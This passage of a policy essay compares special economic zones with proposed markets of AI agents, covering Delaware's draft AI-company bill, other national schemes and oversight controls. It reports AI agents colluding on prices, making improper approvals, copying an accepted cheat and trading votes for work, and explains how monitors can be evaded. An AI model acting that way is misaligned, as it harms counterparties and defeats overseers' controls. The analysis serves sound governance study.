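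Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. However, appointing a safety lead is much easier in a team of nine working for one manager than in a market of rival companies.

### Agents in a market

Few researchers have watched agents trade with each other for real goods. In December 2025, Anthropic set up a private market for 69 of its employees and gave each of them 100 dollars, NDTV reports. Their agents haggled over items such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and the participants were enthusiastic. This bounded agent economy was very small, and its participants were colleagues who had little reason to cheat.

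Karten and colleagues also had five agents run competing firms for 365 simulated days. When each customer compared three firms, 87 per cent of the firms run by one Google model went bankrupt, compared with 67 per cent for an OpenAI model and none for an Anthropic one. The Google model's firms failed because they kept undercutting each other, often pricing below cost. All three models faced the same rules, so an overseer could not have predicted a crash from the rules alone.

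The opposite danger is that agents collude to keep prices high. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to prevent this in a market where two firms repeatedly chose how much to produce of two goods, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could collude by taking one good each, making both near-monopolists. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, and automatic monitoring with public warnings, fines and suspensions.

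The written ban barely reduced collusion. On a scale from 0 to 4, average collusion was 3.10 without rules, 3.02 with the ban and 1.82 with monitoring and sanctions. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without rules and 5.6 per cent of runs with sanctions.

This is encouraging, but the monitor penalised firms for specialising in one good and dominating its market, and the researchers measured collusion by the same signs. Two firms could also keep prices high by splitting both goods equally and each holding back output, but they would score zero for collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), another study of trading agents, concludes that market outcomes alone can neither prove collusion nor rule it out. The monitor's job was also unusually easy, because it had only two firms to watch and full data on their output, and neither firm could return under a new name.

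### Does the record of zones still apply?

Evidence from zones may not carry over to agents, because it describes people who weigh a gain against a fine, and agents may not do so. Cahyono imposed a penalty for each improper approval that was as large as the reward for a correct verdict, and it had no significant effect. When a message explaining the violation was added, misconduct fell sharply in only one of three models. Fines did work in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, perhaps because the agents received a notice every round about their status and how to recover it. Ordinary markets may also work differently with agents. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that in auctions where both buyers and sellers make offers, prices settled at the competitive level less reliably among agents than among people.

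Although agents differ from firms, people still own the agents, run the markets and write the rules. A company that sends a task into an agent market to avoid a law on personal data makes the same calculation as a trader who sends goods through Hong Kong. The company can pay a fine even if its agent is indifferent to one. A market operator that earns a fee on every deal has a reason to tolerate bad customers, and officials who run a trial still want it to succeed.

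There is also some evidence that agents respond to institutions in familiar ways. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, created 24 small worlds, each with six agents that had to solve puzzles to earn the energy to keep running. The agents held elections. In six worlds the winner decided who got the work, and in another six the winner had no power and a computer assigned the work at random. Winners with power gave themselves more of the work, and other agents promised votes in return for access to it. No such bargains appeared where the winner had no power. Replacing the political words with neutral ones changed little. The result is only suggestive, because agents completed just three exchanges of votes for work in the six worlds where winners assigned it, but it resembles the way politicians use zone exemptions to reward supporters.

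The objection holds for findings that depend on physical distance and cost, such as how far a zone's benefits spread or how many containers inspectors must open, so those figures can't be applied to agents. The findings on capture, guarantees to investors and biased trials should carry over much better, because they concern governments, operators and owners. But they carry over only while a person or company that can be found, and has something to lose, is responsible for each agent. There may be nobody to fine if agents ever reach the third level that Qu and colleagues describe, where they cover their own expenses and copy themselves faster than anyone can remove them.

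## Which controls are being built for AI agents, and do they fit the record of zones?

Delaware has detailed draft rules to make sure that someone with something to lose answers for each AI agent, and Argentina has a bill with a similar aim. Oman has created a zone for AI companies by decree, while Uzbekistan and the United Arab Emirates have various plans, only some of which concern agents. The controls proposed for the border of an agent market would make agents easier to trace, but would do much less to stop the people who run the market from favouring it.

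### Delaware's draft, from admission to closure

AI agents can already run businesses without a special law. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes an agent called Luna that has set prices, managed stock and hired staff at a San Francisco shop since April 2026. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would go further and make an agent the legal manager of a new kind of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November, but Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, expects that to happen the following year. Because the bill imposes a tax, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

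AICs would exist only inside a regulatory sandbox. An applicant must be a company or other legal entity organised in Delaware, and would be the AIC's sole owner. The applicant must explain what the agent will do, whom it might harm and how the owner would wind the business down if the state ended the test early. It must also list every state rule it wants to be exempt from, and swear that it can switch the agent off. The Secretary of State's office has ten business days to check the application, and a committee normally decides within 30 days of filing.

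The committee can't waive a rule if the agency that enforces it objects, and it can't waive criminal or consumer protection law at all. The agency's veto is a useful defence against circumvention, since the officials who know what a rule is for can keep it in force.

Another limit may be accidental. An AIC may test its product only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, a term that excludes individuals. Under a literal reading, AICs could trade with companies but not with consumers, much as the Federal Reserve's banking facilities could serve only a restricted list of customers. But AICs must tell counterparties where to complain about consumer protection, which suggests that the drafters expected consumers to be involved.

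Only entities may apply, so there would always be another company between an AIC and any human owner. Applicants must name a contact person and disclose the criminal convictions of key staff. The draft doesn't expressly require them to name the people who ultimately own them, although the committee could ask. One AIC may not own another, but the draft doesn't stop an AIC from owning an ordinary company that applies to own a second AIC. These gaps would let an applicant hide its owner, as a shell firm does in a free trade zone, unless the committee asked the right questions about ownership.

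The owner must put in enough money to make the AIC "adequately capitalized". Let A be the AIC's total assets, L its liabilities (including possible ones), C its cash and near-cash, and K a minimum that the Secretary of State will set. Besides being able to pay its debts on time and having enough capital for its business, the AIC must satisfy

A − L > K and C ≥ K

The draft gives no figure for K. Suppose it is $100,000, and an AIC has assets of $450,000 and debts of $300,000. It would meet the capital requirement if at least $100,000 of the assets were in cash. If its agent caused $1 million of damage, the victim and the other creditors would have $450,000 to share. The owner would lose its investment but owe nothing more, unless it had used the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or had let it stray outside its stated purpose. The capital requirement therefore makes it possible to collect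 a fine, unlike with an empty shell firm, but only up to the amount in the company, and any harm beyond that amount adds nothing to the owner's loss.

Another clause seems to contradict this, because it requires the owner to add money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce that duty. After the judgment, the AIC would have liabilities of 1.3 million dollars and would need assets of more than 1.4 million, so the owner might have to pay in another 950,000. A court would have to decide whether the duty or the shield prevails.

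Critics also disagree about how much the shield would protect. *Alternative Entities* (Jenkins, 2026), a lawyer's blog post, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts it would work as intended, and asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of a dangerous AI. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the shield excessively generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

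Under the Delaware General Assembly draft, the agent must document every action in a signed record. The owner must keep the records for at least two years after the test, including all of the agent's inputs and outputs, so investigators would not have to rely on the agent's own summary. The Secretary of State's office may inspect the records on request, but the draft doesn't require a live feed to the state or oblige any official to read the records. An agent that closed one deal a second would produce about 63 million records in a two-year test.

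The draft also addresses how to prove what a piece of software knew or intended, a problem with no equivalent in zones. It presumes that an agent knows anything it can derive from its training and intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts, so a victim would not have to begin by proving what went on inside the model.

Before dealing with anyone, an AIC must give its owner's name, its registration number and the date the test ends. It must also disclose the liability shield and state that Delaware does not endorse the product. A counterparty that goes ahead accepts that Delaware's Court of Chancery will hear any dispute. This works well if a person reads the notice. If another agent receives it instead, the company behind that agent may never learn that it has agreed to sue only in Delaware.

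The Secretary of State could immediately suspend an AIC, or order its dissolution, on reasonable grounds to believe that the owner had broken the law, gone beyond the approved plan or harmed the state's interests. The owner could appeal to the committee, whose decisions to close or admit a company were final. The legislature could change or repeal the law at any time for existing AICs as well as new ones, whereas Honduras promised its investors protection from such changes.

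The owner of a closed AIC would still have to fulfill its continuing duties or find someone else to do so. If an AIC lost its agent, the owner would have to appoint another within 30 days and run the business in the meantime. Owners would therefore have a reason to keep people who could do the agent's job, which would make it easier for the state to close an AIC that others depended on.

The sandbox would last 30 months and each test up to 24, so a company that wanted the full 24 months would have to start in the first six. The whole law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. The state may take six months to open the sandbox, in which case the sandbox and the law would end together. The committee has until six months after the last test to publish its final report, and interim reports are optional, so legislators might have to decide whether to extend the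 law before they could read the findings.

### The official, the company and the fees

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) presented the plan to the public in July. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. John Nay founded and runs Norm Ai, a start-up that sells AI compliance software and leads the public-private partnership developing the framework for companies to take part. The Next Web objected that the official who would run the scheme had written the proposal with the head of a firm helping to build the scheme.

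The bill's text strengthens this objection. The Secretary of State would chair the committee, run the programme from day to day, set the minimum capital and appoint two of the ten voting members. The governor would appoint four more. Both officials could remove their appointees at any time. These six members and the Secretary would hold seven votes, one more than a decision needs. The Attorney General, the chief justice and the chair of the state's AI Commission would hold the other three.

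Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez disclose their positions in the article but do not discuss the conflict of interest. They defend the scheme by pointing to the capital rules, the notices and the power to shut a system down. They also write that the 30-month limit will leave legislators with a full record, although the final report may come too late for that. Other officials were also behind the bill, which a state committee proposed after studying the subject for a year. The principal drafter was a corporate lawyer, John Mark Zeberkiewicz. Spotlight Delaware could not find out whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the bill. In April, though, the billionaire Mark Cuban posted on X that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency, and the governor, Matt Meyer, replied "On it!"

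On 26 October James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer asking for documents about industry involvement and any safety assessments. He warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on what states may do. Two days later TechSpot reported that the governor's office was reviewing the letter.

Delaware also has a financial interest. Taxes and fees on companies bring in more than 2 billion dollars a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit". Each AIC would pay an annual tax of 1,000 dollars, so a sandbox with a few dozen companies would earn almost nothing, and it would take 20,000 of them to add 1 per cent to the 2 billion. Substantial revenue would come later, if Delaware made the AIC permanent, which gives the state a reason to judge the trial favourably. Outsiders would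 struggle to check that judgment because the companies' records would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The State Auditor could see the records, and would be a better judge of the results than the committee.

### Argentina, Oman, Uzbekistan and the UAE

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill in May 2026 that would create a "non-human corporation", run by AI agents or robots, in which human shareholders are optional. The proposal is part of a replacement for the 1972 company law, so it would apply nationally from the start rather than as a trial. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) notes that even the most autonomous type needs a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. It also needs a human compliance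 officer where money-laundering rules apply.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that removing a clearly accountable person from a company's decisions creates the gap in liability that company law exists to prevent. President Javier Milei, who had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company, replied that a defined legal category would give regulators something identifiable to regulate. Delaware's officials make the same case for the AIC. The argument is reasonable for agents whose owners come forward, but a legal category would not help regulators find the rest.

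Royal Decree 50/2026 has already created Oman's AI zone, which covers about 104,000 square metres in Muscat and is meant for businesses such as semiconductor, robotics and AI firms, according to Oman Observer's *Oman's artificial intelligence (AI) zone in a nutshell* (2026). The country's zone authority will appoint an operator to develop and manage it, and tenants will get tax exemptions and quicker licences, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Oman to Scale AI Ecosystem With New Special Economic Zone*. This is an ordinary special economic zone for companies that make or use AI, and neither account mentions any rules for trade between agents.

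One of Uzbekistan's two separate projects, Enterprise Uzbekistan, will offer foreign technology companies rules based on English law, tax breaks, a commercial court and a regulatory sandbox. The government plans to keep the regime until 2100 and not to make its terms less favourable (Jalolova, *Enterprise Uzbekistan Offers Tech Firms English-Law Framework and Tax Incentives Through 2100*, 2026). That is about 74 years, roughly 50% longer than the longest guarantee at issue in Honduras. In late September the authorities were still finalising the rules for a launch planned for early 2027 (Euronews, *Uzbekistan bets on tax breaks and new rules*, 2026).

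The other project does concern agents. On 3 December the president's office told officials to set up an "agentic economy", and agents are due for testing next year in at least ten areas of public services, banking and state procurement. UzA's *Özbekistonda "agentli iqtisodiyot" ekotizimi yölga qöyiladi* (2026), a report by the state news agency, gives the example of a business owner's agent that finds producers of raw materials, works out prices and transport costs, and drafts a contract. The two projects do not appear to be linked so far. But if companies that operate agents could join Enterprise Uzbekistan, the state might promise them stable terms before its tests had shown which terms it should change.

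The Machine Economy Free Zone in the UAE has the name closest to a bounded agent economy but the least clear legal basis. The blockchain company peaq and Pulsar Group, a venture studio in Abu Dhabi, launched it in June 2025 (peaq's *Welcome to the World's First Machine Economy Free Zone in the UAE*, 2025). They planned to test ways for people to buy shares in robots, and to pay some of the machines' profits to people who had lost work to automation (Fast Company Middle East's *UAE to launch world's first Machine Economy Free Zone*). Peaq has since signed a memorandum with Dubai's virtual assets regulator under which peaq will supply the regulator with anonymised data (Zawya's *peaq and VARA sign landmark MoU targeting regulation of the Machine Economy*). Neither the launch nor the memorandum amounts to a law that suspends other rules inside a boundary. The memorandum also leaves the regulator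 partly dependent on peaq for information about peaq's own market.

| Regime | Latest known status | Does it concern agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware's AIC | Draft, not introduced by 19 November 2026 | Yes, an agent manages the company |
| Argentina's non-human corporation | Bill before Congress in July 2026 | Yes, agents or robots run the company |
| Oman's AI zone | Law, by royal decree | Not specifically |
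| Enterprise Uzbekistan | Rules unfinished in September 2026, launch planned for early 2027 | Not specifically |
| Uzbekistan's "agentic economy" | Instruction to officials, tests planned for 2027 | Yes, in services and procurement |
| Machine Economy Free Zone | Private initiative with planned pilots | Partly, mainly machines that earn money |

### Currency, credentials and three tiers of oversight

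None of these governments has yet built a border around a market of agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest several ways to do it.

One control is a separate agent currency, whose supervised exchange would act as a second line for payments. If a panic led agents to try to sell 50 million dollars' worth of the currency in an hour, and the exchange converted only 1 million a day, outside markets would have time to prepare. But people who needed their money that week might not get it in time.

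Value can also leave as goods. Suppose an agent holds 10,000 dollars' worth of the currency and the exchange charges 5 per cent, so converting it costs 500 dollars. If the agent instead spends the currency on another agent's design file, and the agent's owner sells the file outside for 9,800 dollars, the owner loses only 200. Brokers in Colón used the same method when they moved drug money to Colombia as shoes. The exchange therefore can't charge much more than the cheapest alternative costs without losing business, and an overseer would have to watch the prices of anything easy to resell.

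An agent currency could make a market easier or harder to close, depending on what backs it. If the issuer holds a dollar for every dollar's worth of currency, it can pay everyone back. If it has lent the money out or spent it, closing the market would leave holders with losses, and the government would come under pressure to keep it open.

Verifiable credentials would identify agents. A credential is a statement digitally signed by a trusted issuer, for example that an agent acts for a certain company and may spend up to 1,000 dollars. Anyone can check the signature in a fraction of a second, and the issuer can revoke the credential if the agent misbehaves. An overseer could also use credentials to follow an agent from deal to deal without delaying it. The OECD's findings on counterfeits suggest that this kind of tracking can keep a border both fast and safe.

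Credentials that identify an agent's legal owner would help most against sellers who change their names, like the fraudster in the simulated used-car market. If each rating belonged to the legal owner instead of the account, a new account would inherit the old reputation. But a shell firm can hold a genuine credential. Issuers paid per credential also have a reason to refuse few applicants, so someone would have to supervise the issuers.

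Tomašev and colleagues also propose three tiers of oversight, in which software monitors every transaction, AI systems review the doubtful cases and human experts decide the hardest ones. In the earlier example of a million transactions a day, software caught 500 of the 1,000 forbidden ones but also raised 9,990 false alerts, and checking all the alerts took 109 human reviewers. If an AI reviewer passed on 80 per cent of the correct alerts and 5 per cent of the false ones, people would receive 400 correct alerts and about 500 false ones, which nine or ten reviewers could handle.

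The tiered review that produces this saving also lets through 600 forbidden transactions instead of 500. The number could be higher if the same model ran both automated tiers and missed the same violations in each. A wrong approval might also lead to more violations, because in Vaid's experiments agents widely copied a cheat that the system had accepted. If reviewers looked at one transaction at a time, no tier would catch a series of permitted transactions that together defeat the purpose of a rule, such as the thousands of harmless questions that reveal a hospital's records.

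### Making counterparties refuse

Currency limits and credentials bind only the agents that use them. To reach the others, a government could require agents to register and forbid banks, shops and hosting companies from dealing with unregistered ones. Delaware's draft would require an AIC to show its registration number to counterparties, but would leave them free to deal with agents that have none.

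The argument for a duty to refuse is that it doesn't depend on finding the agent. A copy that moves between servers in several countries may be out of reach, but the shop that takes its orders has an address, a bank account and a business to lose. The duty would also cover foreign agents when they tried to do business in the country. The Federal Reserve relied on banks in much the same way, with apparent success.

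How well it would work depends on what an agent's owner gains by staying unregistered. Let m be the profit on an ordinary deal, h the extra profit from ignoring the rules that come with registration, and r the share of counterparties that refuse. If refusals simply reduce the number of deals, staying unregistered pays when

(1 − r)(m + h) > m

or, solving for r, when

r < h / (m + h)

If a deal earns 10 dollars after the owner pays 5 to follow the rules, the owner will register once a third of counterparties refuse unregistered deals. A fraudster who could earn 1 dollar honestly and 99 more by cheating would not register until 99 per cent refused. The duty should therefore bring in most companies with a real business quite easily, even if many shops ignore it, but it would not be enough to stop criminals.

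There are serious objections to this duty. A bank can check registrations cheaply, but for a small shop each check is an expense, and a mistake could lead to a fine. If the law punished only those who knew that an agent was unregistered, some sellers would avoid asking, like the merchants in Colón. If it also punished honest mistakes, cautious sellers might refuse agents altogether. An agent could also pose as a human customer, and to prevent that a shop would have to check that its customers were human, which would take away some of their privacy. Unregistered agents could still trade with each other, so the duty might push the worst of them into a market that nobody monitors.

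The duty would also make the registrar very powerful. A firm that can't get a zone licence may still operate outside the zone on ordinary terms, but an agent that no bank or shop may serve couldn't do business elsewhere. A registrar influenced by large AI companies could shut out their competitors by making registration slow or expensive, so it would need more independent supervision than Delaware plans for its committee.

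The duty looks worthwhile for banks, payment services and companies that rent out computing power, because they are few, they already check their customers, and most agents need at least one of them. Extending the duty to every shop would add much more cost than protection.

### The controls against the record

The table compares these controls and the main ones in Delaware's draft with five problems from the record of zones. "Leakage" means harm or value that crosses the border despite the control, and "learning" means reliable evidence about whether the rules work.

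| Control | Leakage | Circumvention | Capture | Reversibility | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent currency | Slows payments, but goods and data still carry value out | Little effect on firms that want to avoid a rule, not move money | Issuer gains from growth | Good if the issuer holds full reserves | Shows payments, not harm |
| Credentials | Trace a leak but don't stop it | Shell firms can hold genuine ones | Issuers gain by refusing few | Issuer can revoke them at once | Good, can follow owners across accounts |
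| Three-tier oversight | Stops some forbidden transactions | Weak against lawful detours | Depends on who sets the thresholds | Can halt trades, but not replace lost services | Good if someone publishes the errors |
| Duty to refuse unregistered agents | Strong at banks and hosts, weak elsewhere | Reaches agents based abroad | Registrar controls access to the market | Can cut agents off, even useful ones | Says little about agents that stay out |
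| Delaware's capital and notice rules | Pay for some harm after the event | Little effect | Secretary of State sets the minimum | Owner must fulfil remaining duties | Little effect |
| Delaware's limits on exemptions | Little effect | Strong, agencies can keep their rules | Spread power among agencies | Little effect | Show which rules firms want to avoid |
| Delaware's suspension and expiry | Can stop a known leak | Can end a detour once officials see it | Concentrate power in one office | Strong, with no promise of stable rules | Weak, the final report may come too late |

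The controls protect least against capture. Most of them need a body to admit agents, issue credentials or set a threshold, and in nearly every case that body would gain from a larger market. Better technology won't solve this. The body that promotes the market should not also judge it. In Delaware, a small change to the bill could let the Attorney General or the State Auditor do the judging.

It would also be harder to learn from the controls than it seems. They would produce far more data than any zone has, but Delaware's applicants would decide for themselves whether to take part and which tests to run, which risks the same kind of bias as in China's trials. The draft doesn't require a comparison group or criteria for failure set in advance.

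The draft does best on reversibility, where the zones in Honduras did worst. It sets a time limit, contains no guarantees about future rules and requires owners to plan for closure before they start. Reversibility will be harder to preserve if the AIC succeeds, because companies that want to invest for 20 years will ask for guarantees like those Uzbekistan already offers.

### When jurisdictions compete for agents

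Competition between governments can improve rules. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez point out that several kinds of company, including the public benefit corporation, were controversial at first and later became common. If one state tried a capital requirement and published what went wrong, others could learn from it at no risk to themselves. China's localities competed to try out reforms this way, but the central government could stop a bad experiment and sometimes did. No authority has that power over Delaware, Argentina and Uzbekistan together.

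Without one, much depends on who bears the harm. Suppose a jurisdiction earns a fee f from each company, the company causes expected harm H each year, and a share s of the harm falls on the jurisdiction's own residents. If the government counts only its own gains and losses, it will admit the company when

f > sH

Delaware has about 0.3 per cent of the US population. If an AIC's harm were spread evenly over the country, the 1,000-dollar tax would cover Delaware's share until the total harm reached about 330,000 dollars a year. This could tempt the state to accept harm that falls mostly on other states. The draft reduces the temptation during the trial by limiting AICs to the Delaware market, where a bad decision would hurt the state's own residents and businesses. A permanent AIC could presumably trade across the country, as other Delaware companies do, and the temptation would return.

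The companies that choose a jurisdiction also have different interests from the people affected by the choice. An agent's owner may prefer a place that requires little capital and few records, while the customer would prefer stricter requirements but has no say. The Next Web describes Milei's government as courting AI ventures that would rather not answer to a regulator. If such companies could sell everywhere on equal terms, other countries would have to handle complaints about companies that pay their taxes in Argentina.

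Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez give the opposite warning, that if the United States offers no accountable home for autonomous companies, the business will move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. American banks did move business to the Caribbean before the Federal Reserve created its facilities. But Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez offer no comparable evidence about agents, and the shop in San Francisco shows that at least some owners are content to stay. A government that accepts the argument without evidence could use it to justify almost any concession.

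Legal duties on agents' counterparties would change what governments compete over. If American banks had to refuse any agent without an identifiable owner and a minimum of capital, an owner would gain little by moving somewhere laxer, because the agent would still have to meet the American standard to get paid. Jurisdictions could then attract companies with quicker decisions, better courts or clearer rules, but not by excusing them from responsibility for harm. The OECD applies the same principle when it advises stricter checks on shipments from zones outside its code of conduct.

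The Delaware General Assembly draft lets the committee make mutual recognition agreements with foreign regulators, under which companies admitted elsewhere could operate in Delaware's sandbox. Such an agreement would be useful with a country that has similar standards and shares its records. But if the other country required no capital, owners would have a reason to register there first and then enter Delaware, and Delaware's own capital minimum would protect very few people.
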